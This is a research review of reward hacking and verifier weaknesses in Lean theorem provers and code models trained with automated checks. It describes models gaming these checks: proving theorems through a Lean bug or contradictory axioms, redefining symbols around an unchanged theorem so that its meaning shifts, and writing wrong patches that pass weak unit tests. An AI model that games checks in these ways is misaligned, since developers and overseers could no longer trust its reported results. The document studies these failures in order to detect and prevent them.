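Rute (2025), in *ProverBench*, started a separate thread about such mistakes, which includes an example from the miniF2F test set. The problem gives $(\sqrt[4]{11})^{3x-3}=\tfrac15$ and asks for $(\sqrt[4]{11})^{6x+2}$. The intended solution squares the given equation and multiplies by $11^2$, which gives $\tfrac{121}{25}$. The formal version writes the fourth root as 11 to the power 1/4, but Lean interpreted 1/4 as whole-number division, which rounds down to 0. Since $11^0=1$ and every power of 1 is 1, the hypothesis became $1=\tfrac15$. Anything follows from a false hypothesis, including the right answer. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved the theorem this way, so at least one of its 217 test solutions does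 not solve the intended problem.

The thread is mainly about ProverBench, a set of 325 problems that DeepSeek released with the model. Alex Meiburg found that roughly a third of the files declared axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Some only carried over the result of an earlier part of the same question, but others were contradictory. In one problem, a particular linear function $T$ is meant to satisfy $T(1,0)=3$, but the file declares that every linear function does. The zero function doesn't, so the axiom makes it possible to prove any statement. Rute warned that the model might have raised its score by "solving" several problems of this kind.

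Misstatements can also make a problem impossible to prove. Another ProverBench theorem gives the remainder when a certain product is divided by a prime $p$, with one answer for primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 and another for those that leave remainder 1. The formal version applies the second answer to all other primes, including 2, for which it is false, so failing to prove it isn't evidence of a weakness in the prover. Joseph Myers argued in Jiang's thread that such mistakes matter little when a prover solves 49 problems out of 657, but could matter a great deal once provers solve 80 or 90% of a benchmark.

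These weren't isolated slips. The audit of five Lean benchmarks that Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman published in June 2026 found both kinds of mistake.

Zhu thought that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 might have learned during training to recognise and exploit misstated theorems. This is possible, and according to Jiang's thread the revised paper gives another example, from a benchmark of combinatorics problems. But a prover finds a contradiction like $1=\tfrac15$ as soon as it simplifies the hypothesis, which is an ordinary first step, so even a prover that wasn't looking for misstated theorems would find some. Showing that training taught the model to look for them would require measuring how often it proves deliberately broken statements before and after training.

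### LongCat-Flash-Prover and the text around the theorem

In the second prover, the exploit spread during training. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes a model with 560 billion parameters, about 27 billion of them active for any one token. The model translates problems into Lean, sketches proofs as smaller lemmas, and writes complete proofs, revising them in response to Lean's error messages. The team built the training data with expert iteration, then used reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO. The variant ignores a token if the software that generates attempts and the software that updates the model assign it very different probabilities.

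The team's Lean server ran version 4.15, which no longer had the bug that DeepSeek's model exploited. The weakness was instead in the pipeline, which checked only that the file compiled and that the target theorem still had its original wording. It let the model edit everything around the theorem, since real proofs often need extra definitions and lemmas. But the meaning of a theorem depends on the definitions in force when Lean reads it, so a model could change what the theorem meant without changing its wording.

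A participant in Jiang's thread had demonstrated the danger in May 2025. He redefined the square-root symbol before stating a theorem, and Lean accepted the theorem even though it appeared to state that $\sqrt2=2$. SafeVerify caught the change because it compares statements after Lean has interpreted them.

In the LongCat run, the share of training attempts that passed rose sharply around step 80. Moya and colleagues' theorem implies that a training log alone can't show whether such a rise is real, and the team had to investigate further to discover that the model was exploiting the editable text in several ways. The team wrote a parser that turns each file into a syntax tree and looks for forbidden changes, added it to the reward, and resumed training from step 80.

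They then had two models that shared their first 80 training steps. One had continued to step 100 with the old reward, and the other had continued to step 96 with the repaired reward. Each model wrote proofs for 1,024 training problems.

| Check | Exploiting model, step 100 | Repaired run, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| The file compiles | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| The theorem also keeps its wording | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
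| The surrounding text also passes the parser | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

The exploiting model looks far better under the old reward check but is far worse under the strict check. Its verifier gap, the drop in pass rate from the old check to the strict one, is 69.6 percentage points. Of the 999 proofs that would have earned the old reward, 713 break the rules.

### What the exploit displaced

The exploiting model produced 213 (43%) fewer valid proofs than the other model, even though it had trained for four more steps. The two counts would have been about the same if the exploit had only added false proofs on problems that the model couldn't solve anyway. So the exploit replaced real proofs on some problems, at least in what the model wrote.

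This can happen because the old check gave valid and fake proofs the same full reward, so nothing favoured a valid proof, which is usually harder to find. Once nearly every attempt passes, a GRPO-style update also has very little training signal, because when all the attempts in a group pass, each has an advantage of zero. If each attempt on every problem independently had a 97.6% chance of passing, about two-thirds of groups of 16 (the size used for R1-Zero) would contain no failures and so provide no signal. In the remaining groups, the update would mostly make the rare failures less likely, whether or not they were genuine attempts at a valid proof.

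The numbers don't show whether the exploiting model had forgotten how to prove the theorems or had kept the ability and stopped using it. The team doesn't report how many valid proofs the model wrote at step 80, so part of the difference between the runs could be progress that only the repaired run made. Resuming the repaired training from step 100 instead of step 80 would have helped to show whether the model had forgotten, because a model that still had the skill should quickly return to writing valid proofs.

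In the repaired run, the parser rejected 203 (29%) of the 702 proofs that would have passed the old check. Since these proofs now get no reward, they probably reflect habits the model had formed by step 80 and didn't lose in 16 steps. Some may also be legitimate proofs that the parser wrongly rejected.

The strict check isn't fully independent here either, because the repaired run trained against the parser. Any trick the parser misses would count among the 499 successes. The exploiting model never trained against the parser, so the comparison could favor the repaired run, although it would take a lot of undetected cheating to explain a difference of 213 proofs after only 16 steps. Checking the proofs with a different tool, such as SafeVerify, would help. The 1,024 problems also came from the training set, so the results are little guide to how either model would do on new ones.

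The final model does well on the standard benchmarks, where the team also applied strict checks. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* reports 97.1% on the miniF2F test set with 72 attempts per problem, and 41.5% on PutnamBench with 118, using a search method that repeatedly splits lemmas into smaller ones. The PutnamBench score isn't exactly comparable with DeepSeek's 47 problems, about 7%, because the team used a different search method and replaced benchmark statements it judged to be mistranslated with versions written by its own model.

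### Scores outside Lean

The team also tested the prover on ordinary mathematics, science and programming, and compared it with LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601, its earlier general reasoning model.

| Benchmark | Earlier model | Prover | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 99.6 | 97.7 | −1.9 |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 93.4 | 90.8 | −2.6 |
| IMO-AnswerBench (mathematics) | 78.6 | 77.3 | −1.3 |
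| AMO-Bench, English (mathematics) | 61.6 | 62.2 | +0.6 |
| AMO-Bench, Chinese (mathematics) | 56.8 | 57.3 | +0.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 80.5 | 79.2 | −1.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 82.8 | 81.8 | −1.0 |
| OJBench (code) | 42.2 | 41.8 | −0.4 |

Six scores are lower and two are slightly higher, with an average change of about −0.9 points. The team concludes that training on formal proofs weakened the model's informal reasoning somewhat, and calls the loss acceptable.

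The comparison can't really establish that. The prover was trained from the same partly trained base model as the earlier model, not from the finished version, and its training data mixed formal proofs with general material from the earlier model's data. Any difference in the mix or the amount of training could move scores by a point or two. The table does rule out a large benefit. Learning to write proofs that Lean accepts didn't make this model noticeably better at mathematics in ordinary language, and the exploit is unlikely to explain this, since the final prover was trained with the repaired reward.

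### Stricter proof checks

*DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (Rute, 2025), written after the DeepSeek discovery, covers the checks that the developers could have run. Several obvious ones would have missed the false proofs.

| Check, in Lean 4.9 | Would it have caught DeepSeek's false proofs? |
|---|---|
| Compile the file and look for errors | No |
| Export the proved theorems and run them through the kernel again | No, because Lean never exported the false theorem |
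| List the axioms that the theorem depends on | Yes, because Lean complains that the theorem doesn't exist |
| Look for the required theorem in the compiled file and compare it with a reference copy | Yes, because the theorem is missing |

Rute calls rechecking exported proofs with the kernel the gold standard in general, but here there would have been nothing to check. The command that lists a theorem's axioms is meant to reveal placeholders and non-standard assumptions. It caught this bug only by accident, because there was no theorem whose axioms it could list.

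While investigating, Zhu found another bug, in Lean 4.19, that behaves the opposite way. Compiling the file produces an error, but the axiom list can wrongly show no sign that a theorem is incomplete. A developer who ran only one of these two checks would therefore miss the bug in one of the versions. Another Lean bug became public in September 2026, so a check that is adequate for one release may not be for the next.

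Comparing the compiled theorem with a reference copy gives broader protection. SafeVerify takes one file with the required statement and another with the model's attempt. It checks that the theorem is present, that it has the same meaning in both files, that the kernel accepts its proof, and that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. These checks catch both DeepSeek's missing theorems and the altered square root. The LongCat parser instead works on the text of the file, so its designers have to anticipate which kinds of edits could change a theorem's meaning.

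A stricter check can also reject good proofs. When one user ran DeepSeek's miniF2F solutions in Lean 4.19 instead of 4.9, 73 failed, mostly because Lean's library had since renamed theorems that the proofs used. Anyone who used the newer version as the reference verifier would have found a gap of nearly 17 points, although only one of the proofs was false.

The maintainer of SafeVerify advised laboratories to use the safest possible proof check during training, not only in the final evaluation. This slows training, since each of a very large number of attempts takes more work to check, but finding out afterwards that the model has learned to exploit a bug would be worse. Even with a safer check, training would still reward proofs of misstated theorems. The LongCat team tries to keep misstated theorems out of its training data by having a language model compare each formal statement with the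 original problem, but the language model can make mistakes.

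## Lean provers tested with renamed theorems and other proof assistants

Stricter checks catch false proofs, but a prover that writes only valid proofs may still depend on familiar theorem names, the usual wording of a problem, or the parts of Lean's library it practised with. Researchers have tested this by changing the names, the form of the problem and the proof assistant. These tests measure how much of a prover's skill carries over to the changed conditions. They don't measure a verifier gap, since every proof that passes is meant to be valid.

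### Arithmetic with random names

The Natural Number Game teaches people Lean by having them build arithmetic from a few axioms about zero and "the next number". Players may use only the theorems they have already proved and a few basic tactics, the commands that make up a Lean proof. Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, turned the game's 68 theorems into a test by scrambling the names of every definition, operator, axiom and theorem. A model then has to work out from the axioms that a certain string of symbols means addition.

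Li used six noise levels $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, replacing each character with probability $\lambda^{2.5}$ and also inserting and deleting some characters. This replaces about one character in ten at $\lambda=0.4$ and leaves nothing of the original name at $\lambda=1$. Five models tried every theorem five times at each level. The prompt included the renamed axioms, the earlier theorems and the permitted tactics.

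| Model | Did accuracy vary with the noise level? | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes, it fell | 0.0001 |
| GPT-4o | Yes, it fell | 0.024 |
| GPT-5 | Not detectably | 0.086 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Not detectably | 0.157 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Not detectably | 0.308 |

Li shows the accuracies only in a chart, and the p-values don't measure how far each model's accuracy fell. With five runs per level, the test could easily miss a small drop, and GPT-5's p-value is close to the usual threshold of 0.05. All five models also took significantly longer on the renamed problems. Li attributes this to harder reasoning, but the times include server delays, and random strings usually take more tokens to write than ordinary words.

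DeepSeek-Prover-V2 learned from proofs that Lean accepted, and DeepSeek-R1 learned largely from checked answers. Both held up under renaming, which is evidence against the idea that such training mainly teaches a model to associate familiar names with familiar proofs. It isn't evidence that the training made them robust, because the five models differ in many other ways and Li didn't test any of them before and after reinforcement learning.

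The drops in performance are also hard to interpret. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 evidently used the names as clues, as a mathematician would. Renaming may have removed meaning they relied on, or a cue for recalling solutions to a well-known game. Li points out that a model could also do well on the renamed game by recalling the standard proofs, because the game still has the structure of ordinary arithmetic and a model could recognise it. None of the models wrote that it had done this, but a model could do it without writing it down.

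### Inequalities with small changes

Changing the problem itself hurts performance far more. In *Ineq-Comp*, Zhao, Geng and colleagues (2025) altered each of 75 fairly easy competition inequalities in two ways. For example, suppose the original is $(a+b)^2\ge4ab$ for non-negative numbers. Multiplying it by a copy with new variables gives $(a+b)^2(c+d)^2\ge16abcd$. Replacing the variables with their squares gives $(a^2+b^2)^2\ge4a^2b^2$. Anyone who can prove the original should find both easy, and Zhao and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 handles such problems easily in ordinary language.

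The Lean provers did not. These are their pass rates with 32 attempts on the 25 problems about the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means (AM-GM):

| Model | Original | Duplicated | Substituted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 48.1% | 0.0% | 8.2% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 48.6% | 0.4% | 14.0% |
| STP | 59.1% | 14.3% | 23.2% |
| Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B | 59.4% | 11.7% | 45.2% |
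| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 75.0% | 58.6% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 48.8% | 10.9% | 21.1% |

The model in the last row is a general reasoning model, not a specialised Lean prover. With 3,200 attempts, the general model, Goedel-Prover-SFT and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL each solved 60% of the originals. The general model solved 44% of the duplicated versions, while the two provers each solved 4%, or one problem out of 25. The general model is several times larger, so the comparison doesn't prove that specialised training made the provers narrow, but it shows that models with equal scores on the originals can have very different abilities.

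The proofs suggest a reason. Most of the provers relied on nlinarith, a Lean tactic that searches automatically for an algebraic proof, and supplied it with facts such as "this square is non-negative". They often named the AM-GM inequality in their comments but didn't use it in the proof. Duplicating an inequality doubles the number of variables and raises the degree, which makes nlinarith's search much harder, whereas a person would just prove each half and multiply. If this explains the falls, the provers had learned which problems Lean's automation can finish, so their skill depended on the tool even though their proofs were valid.

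DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B did much better on the duplicated problems, perhaps because its developers trained it on problems broken into subgoals. But averaged over all 75 originals, it dropped from 66% to 47% on duplicated problems and to 42% on substituted ones.

Zhao and colleagues then gave several general models the Lean proof of the original inequality and asked for a proof of the altered one. They stress that the models still struggled, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B could often reuse the proof it was given. With 128 attempts, the extra proof raised its pass rate in five of the six groups of problems, including from 33% to 84% on duplicated Cauchy–Schwarz inequalities. In the duplicated AM-GM group, the rate fell from 19% to 16%.

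Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned Goedel-Prover-SFT on roughly 8,000 proofs that Lean had accepted, which another model had written for thousands of altered AM-GM inequalities. This is close to a single round of expert iteration. With 3,200 attempts, the prover's pass rate on the duplicated AM-GM problems rose from 4% to 56%, but those problems came from the same 25 originals as the training problems. The prover barely improved on inequalities from other originals.

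### Equivalent statements of one theorem

The altered inequalities are slightly harder than the originals, so some fall is reasonable. Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, avoided much of this problem by rewriting the 488 miniF2F problems into about 5,700 statements and having Lean certify that each was equivalent to its original. They tested whether a prover has the same chance of success on equivalent statements, a property they call success invariance. These are the pass rates with eight attempts, without lengthy reasoning first:

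| Prover | Validation, original | Validation, rewritten | Test, original | Test, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 78.4% | 71.1% | 61.7% | 59.7% |
| Goedel-Prover-DPO | 58.6% | 53.9% | 52.9% | 49.5% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 57.7% | 51.6% | 51.7% | 47.4% |

DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's score fell by 7.3 points on the validation problems but only 2.0 on the test problems. Olejniczak and colleagues attribute this to wording that the developers had used when selecting the model. DeepSeek had probably also trained on proofs of the validation problems. Under either explanation, the model depends more on the original wording for problems that its developers had used.

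The average hides large swings on individual theorems. In some cases the prover failed all 64 attempts at the original and succeeded on all 16 attempts at a rewritten version. A user can exploit this by spreading attempts across several wordings. If $N$ attempts are divided equally among $K$ wordings with success rates $s_1,\dots,s_K$, the chance of at least one proof is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{K}(1-s_i)^{N/K}.$$

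Suppose a prover never succeeds with one wording of a problem but succeeds on half its attempts with another. Eight attempts on a wording chosen at random produce a proof about 50% of the time, but four attempts on each produce one 94% of the time. On the altered Ineq-Comp problems, splitting attempts across wordings raised DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's success rate from 37.3% to 45.5% with 64 attempts and no retraining, so some of its failures there came from the wording and not from a lack of skill.

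*MathAdv* (Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026) had experts restate 30 problems more freely. Goedel-Prover-V2 proved six of them only in the original form and none only in the new form. If neither form were easier, a split that lopsided would occur about 3% of the time, but this was one of 14 systems, and six of the others had a split of four to two. The new versions may also be harder to prove in Lean. One, for example, replaces an explicit description of a triangle with "the smallest convex set" containing its corners, so the prover must first show that the two descriptions match.

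Yuan and colleagues also asked for answers in ordinary language, which gives a rare comparison before and after reinforcement learning under Lean. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 rose from 9.1% to 11.3% on the Lean proofs and from 32.1% to 37.0% on the direct answers. The five-point gain on direct answers may be noise rather than transfer, because the same trained model scored 42.0% on them when Yuan and colleagues listed it with a proof-search method, which involves no further training. LongCat-Flash-Prover's informal scores showed no large benefit from formal training either.

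### Learning from Lean and Rocq together

Rocq (formerly Coq) is an older proof assistant with a logic similar to Lean's but its own syntax, tactics and libraries. In *ProofWala*, Thakur, Tsoukalas and colleagues (2025) trained three small models (220 million parameters each) to predict the next tactic in a proof. One was trained on Lean proofs, one on Rocq proofs and one on both. All three had the same number of training steps, so the joint model was trained on each Lean proof about half as often as the Lean-only model. A search program then used each model's suggestions to look for complete proofs.

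| Test set | Theorems | One proof assistant | Both | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library | 991 | 28.3% | 30.6% | 0.018 |
| MathComp (Rocq, algebra) | 536 | 30.2% | 30.5% | 0.355 |
| GeoCoq (Rocq, geometry) | 505 | 34.5% | 35.8% | 0.135 |
| CompCert (Rocq, a verified compiler) | 501 | 20.8% | 22.0% | 0.191 |
| CategoryTheory (Rocq), after more training on it | 101 | 45.5% | 53.5% | 0.008 |

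These are pass rates with five attempts. The joint model did better on all five test sets, but only the Mathlib and CategoryTheory gains were statistically significant, and the Mathlib gain would not be significant after a strict correction for running five tests. With a single attempt, the joint model was slightly worse on MathComp and GeoCoq. The benefit is probably real but small, except on CategoryTheory, where the joint model found eight more proofs.

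Thakur and colleagues looked for Lean theorems that might explain those additional proofs. One pair concerns functions that return other functions. If $f(a)$ is itself a function, "uncurrying" $f$ gives a function of two inputs that returns $f(a)(b)$. The Rocq theorem states that one can get the same result by applying $f$ to the first input and then evaluating the outcome at the second:

$$\mathrm{eval}\circ\mathrm{first}(f)\approx\mathrm{uncurry}(f).$$

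The joint model proved the Rocq theorem, and the Rocq-only model failed. The Lean training data included the special case where $f$ is the identity, which states that uncurrying the identity gives evaluation. This fits with transfer from Lean to Rocq, but Thakur and colleagues picked the example after seeing the results. A firmer test would retrain the joint model without the Lean theorem and check whether it could still prove the Rocq theorem.

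The experiment shows that Lean and Rocq proofs share structure a model can learn from. But people wrote all the proofs in the training data, so the experiment can't show whether a model rewarded by Lean for its own attempts learns that shared structure or only habits that suit Lean.

### Moving existing proofs

Two results from 2026 seem to conflict on how well models translate between proof assistants. *ITPEval* (Wu, George and Anandkumar, 2026) tested five models on translating files of proofs among Lean, Rocq, Isabelle and HOL Light. The best model, GPT-5.5, succeeded on 36 of 696 translations of files from real libraries. Later that year, *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI agents had moved most of CompCert from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that it preserves the meaning of programs.

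| | ITPEval | CompCert4Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Translate one file | Port 154 Rocq modules, about 149,000 lines |
| Attempts | One | Repeated over six weeks |
| Error messages from the proof assistant | None | Throughout |
| Human direction | None | One expert, 1,071 interactions |
| Partial success | Counts as failure | Agents kept finished proofs and retried the rest |
| Result | 36 of 696 files | All 4,908 proof obligations |

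In ITPEval, one error anywhere fails a whole library file, and these files contain 21 lemmas on average. If a model translated each lemma correctly 87% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all 21 right in a single attempt only about 5% of the time, which is close to GPT-5.5's score. An agent that can read the errors and fix them would have a far better chance of getting the whole file right.

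Wu and colleagues conclude that mismatched libraries were the largest source of failure they measured. A translator must know whether the target library has a result, what it is called there, and what form it takes. On self-contained files, which supply their own definitions, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 57 of 192 translations (30%), compared with 5% on the library files. A shared logic helped only a little. Across all the models, success rates for proofs were between 2.2% and 4.5% for every combination of logics.

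Humans helped the CompCert agents more with organising the work than with the mathematics. Wang and colleagues classify 88.8% of the human interactions as workflow and coordination, and only three as technical direction. But the coordination caught a serious failure. The agents first translated the definitions and theorem statements, and the first audit found that 1,091 statements had become simply "True", which is trivial to prove. The files still compiled. If the agents had gone straight on to the proofs, Lean would have accepted proofs of all 1,091 statements, even though they would not have proved the original theorems.

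A milder version of this problem affects ITPEval's separate statement-translation task, which involves no proofs. Models translated 322 competition statements into a form Lean accepted, and an automatic check confirmed that 174 (54%) were equivalent to the reference version. Some of the others may also be equivalent, because the check can miss equivalences.

Wang and colleagues also ran the same model, GPT-6-astra, on both the Lean and Rocq versions of the compiler, with 24 hours to make the compiled programs faster while keeping the correctness proof intact. Programs compiled with the Lean version ended up running 11.7% faster than those from the original compiler, and programs compiled with the Rocq version ran 2.3% faster. The agent completed 106 full builds in Lean and 40 in Rocq. This suggests that the model works better in Lean, but each system had only one run, the two compilers differed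 at the start, and Lean's automation or the layout of the code may account for some of the difference.

### Tools, syntax and published solutions

*Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (Viennot, Baudart and Lelarge, 2026) compares how four models did on the miniF2F test problems in Rocq with different tools. With only the compiler, the three stronger models solved between 43% and 54% of the problems. The same three solved between 76% and 88% with tools that let them apply one tactic at a time, see what remained to prove and go back. An experimenter who gave a model good tools in Lean but only a compiler in Rocq could therefore mistake a 30-point gap caused by the tools for a failure to transfer.

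Unfamiliar syntax can have a similar effect, since a model may know the argument but write it in the wrong language. Viennot and colleagues' tools include "Lean-ism hints", apparently meant for models that bring Lean habits into Rocq. In a trial of 120 attempts, adding the hints gained seven proofs and lost five, so these habits were either uncommon in the trial or hard to correct with a hint.

Published solutions can distort a comparison between Lean and Rocq in either direction. If a model has memorised Lean proofs of benchmark problems, its Lean score will be too high, which exaggerates its drop in Rocq. But it may also translate a Lean proof it remembers, which would make its Rocq score look like independent reasoning. Viennot and colleagues chose Rocq partly to reduce contamination, but they can't rule out that developers trained the models with existing Lean tools. Memorised answers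 are a smaller worry for CompCert4Lean, because Wang and colleagues know of no earlier Lean port that the agents could have copied.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained a model by reinforcement learning in one proof assistant and measured how its performance changed in another. The closest result is in *Steering Language Models for Theorem Proving* (Kirtania and Iyer, 2025). They tested InternLM2.5-StepProver, a model already trained by expert iteration on Lean problems, on PutnamBench in Lean and Rocq. It proved 6 of 657 problems in Lean and none of 412 in Rocq. When they adjusted its activations to encourage informal reasoning, it proved 7 in Lean and 1 in Rocq.

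These numbers are too small to show much. Even if the model were equally good in both languages, all six of its proofs would be in Lean about 5% of the time. The model also has no Rocq score from before the expert iteration, so it may already have been unable to write Rocq proofs.

A better experiment would start with a model that can already write some proofs in both Lean and Rocq, reward it only for Lean proofs, and test it in both languages before and after training. ITPEval includes 316 competition problems stated in all four proof assistants, which could serve as matched tests, although new problems would be safer. The model would need equivalent tools in each language. Training a second copy for the same time with Rocq as the verifier would show how much improvement was possible in Rocq.

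If the Lean-trained copy closed much of that gap in Rocq, it would have learned something about proving theorems that doesn't depend on Lean. If it improved only in Lean, it might have learned Lean's library and automation, which is useful but narrower. Briefly training both copies on Rocq examples could then show whether the Lean-trained copy lacked general proving skill or just Rocq's vocabulary, because a model that had learned to prove theorems in general should improve faster than the same model without the Lean training.

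## Code models trained on weak unit tests and scored on stronger ones

Researchers have run the kind of controlled comparison for programming that is missing for proof assistants. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained the same small model twice on the same problems, once with weak tests as the training verifier and once with much stronger ones. Zhang preregistered the main analysis, fixing the questions, measures and thresholds in writing before collecting the data.

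These weak tests came from a benchmark that developers train models on, whereas other experiments add random or planted errors to a verifier. A wrong program that passes the weak tests once will pass them every time, so the errors don't average out over training.

### One model and two sets of tests

MBPP is a set of short Python problems, such as finding the longest run of capital letters in a string. Each comes with about three tests. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 automatically generated tests per problem.

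Zhang used GRPO to train the code model Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP problems for 400 steps. Programs earned the reward by passing the original tests in the weak-test arm and the extra tests in the strong-test arm. Everything else was the same, and each arm had five runs with different random seeds. Zhang then gave both arms 292 new problems, 128 from MBPP and 164 from a similar benchmark, HumanEval+, and scored all the answers with the extra tests.

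During training, 58.8% of attempts in the weak-test arm earned the reward, compared with 50.4% in the strong-test arm. The 8.37-point difference came from false positives. In the weak-test arm, 8.8% of all attempts passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and 50.0% passed both.

On the new problems, the strong-test arm scored 0.20 points higher. Zhang had decided in advance to treat the average harm as small if the upper confidence bound on this gap was below 1.5 points. The bound was 0.75, and five other ways of calculating it gave values between 0.70 and 1.07.

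The result is less reassuring than it looks because neither arm improved much. Scores rose by 2.3 to 2.9 points on MBPP and by 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+, so a loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of the gain.

### What the weak tests rewarded

The weak-test arm produced 2,821 false positives in about 32,000 attempts. Zhang classified all of them using written rules and found real bugs in 1,342 (47.6%). The 95% interval is wide, from 36% to 61%, because many of the programs were answers to the same few problems.

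Most of the others failed because of the extra tests, not because the program was wrong:

| Problem | Why an acceptable program could fail |
|---|---|
| Longest run of capital letters | The reference solution has a bug, so 48 of the 102 tests require wrong answers. For "Aaa" they require 0 instead of 1. |
| A sum of squares | Three tests use decimals such as 1000000.0, although the problem allows only whole numbers. |
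| Discarding names that start with a lowercase letter | The reference solution adds a condition about the other letters that the problem never mentions. |
| Checking whether brackets balance | One test uses an empty string, and the problem doesn't say whether that counts as balanced. |

The share of real bugs fell from 68.8% to 47.6% as Zhang found more of these faults. By the final count, about 7% of the programs that earned the reward were definitely wrong, roughly half what the raw comparison of the two test sets suggests.

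The experiment therefore compared a verifier that accepts some wrong programs with one that rejects some right ones. The strong-test arm may have learned less than it would have with accurate tests, which would make the weak tests look less harmful than they were. But Zhang scored both arms with the kind of tests used to train the strong-test arm, which should have helped that arm.

### Selection or learned exploitation

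The weak tests gave the model many chances to learn from wrong programs. In 11.9% of the groups that contained an accepted program, every accepted program failed the extra tests, so only false positives received a positive advantage. If the model had been learning to exploit the tests, false positives should have made up a growing share of its accepted programs. That share was 15.3% in samples from the untrained model, 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Selection predicts a steady share because GRPO gives right and wrong programs the same advantage if both pass.

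Zhang also checked whether the errors existed before training. On 11 problems where false positives kept recurring, Zhang sampled programs from the untrained models and kept those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On nine of the 11, these programs gave the typical wrong output at least as often as the trained models' false positives did. Some of those outputs weren't really wrong, since the 11 include all four problems in the table above and another where the extra tests reject slow programs. But the same was true of five of the six remaining problems.

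How widely a trick can be used may explain the contrast with the Lean provers. LongCat-Flash-Prover could change the text around almost any theorem, so a reward for doing this on one problem encouraged it on others. A bug in a bracket checker doesn't help with a sum-of-squares problem. Zhang's model also had few chances to learn errors specific to one problem, because 400 steps with 16 attempts each, in groups of eight, covered each of the 250 problems only about three times.

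Zhang therefore trained two other models, DeepSeek-Coder and Llama, for 800 steps with three seeds per arm, and again found no growth. The DeepSeek-Coder experiment could probably have detected a rise of 0.43 points per 100 steps in the share of groups whose accepted programs were all false positives. But the Llama experiment would have missed a four-point rise over the whole run about 63% of the time. Even in 800 steps, each problem came up only about six times.

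### Predicting where the tests will fail

Before training, Zhang ran what the paper calls a static leakiness audit. The model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and Zhang ran them all against both sets of tests. A problem's leakiness is the share of programs that fail the extra tests among those that pass the original ones. If ten programs pass the original tests and four of those fail the extra tests, the leakiness is 0.4.

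The audit predicted well where false positives would appear. On the 77 training problems with some measured leakiness, 45.9% of rewarded attempts were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. The rank correlation between a problem's leakiness and its share of false positives during training was 0.80, where 1 means identical order. This is further evidence for selection, because an audit of the untrained model could hardly have predicted the trained model's errors if training had replaced the old errors with new ones.

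Half of the false positives came from 18 problems, so a developer could remove many of them by repairing a few sets of tests. But 16 samples can easily miss a leak, especially if few of them pass the original tests, and training revealed leaks in 74 problems that had looked clean. The audit also requires stronger tests, and a developer who already has those for every problem could train on them instead, unless they take too long to run on every attempt. One audit may work for several models, since leakiness scores for different models had correlations of 0.69 to 0.75.

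Knowing where the tests fail doesn't show how much harm they will do. On the 47 new MBPP problems with measured leakiness, the weak-test arm was 1.60 points behind. Five problems accounted for 60% of that difference. When Zhang repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder, the weak-test arm was 1.39 points ahead on such problems.

The main measurements held up better in the replications:

| | Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | Llama 3.2 1B |
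|---|---|---|---|
| Real bugs among false positives | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |
| Correlation between leakiness and false positives in training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| False-positive share, leaky minus other problems (points) | 43.8 | 45.6 | 34.4 |

Zhang checked the Llama false positives least thoroughly, so the 62.8% figure is probably too high. The average gap on new problems stayed within the 1.5-point limit for all three models, but Llama's MBPP results alone couldn't rule out a larger loss.

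When models of this size wrote short programs over a few hundred training steps, weak tests mainly inflated the training reward. A more capable model might find tricks that work on many problems, and longer tasks give it more chances to find them.

### Wrong patches in real software

Coding agents are models that can read and edit the files of a software project. Their training tasks often come from GitHub. In these tasks, the agent receives an issue, which describes a bug or a missing feature, and must write a patch, a set of changes to the code. The tests usually come from the pull request in which a human programmer proposed the original fix.

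Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had language models try to write wrong patches that pass such tests. The paper's first version reported finding one for 28.6% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 tasks, and for at least 25% of a small sample from R2E-Gym, a training set. Zhang quotes these figures. Rajan later ran each patch alongside the human fix and found that, for three of the 14 SWE-bench tasks counted as vulnerable, the tests had passed only with the correct fix. The SWE-bench figure fell to 22.4%, and the R2E-Gym result became two to four of 16 tasks.

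The revised audit also shows how much the result depends on the attacker:

| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch that behaves differently from the human fix | Tasks where the difference appears on an input the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing part of the human fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is stricter, because a valid patch can differ from the human fix on other inputs. The last row is closest to training, where a model doesn't see the fix.

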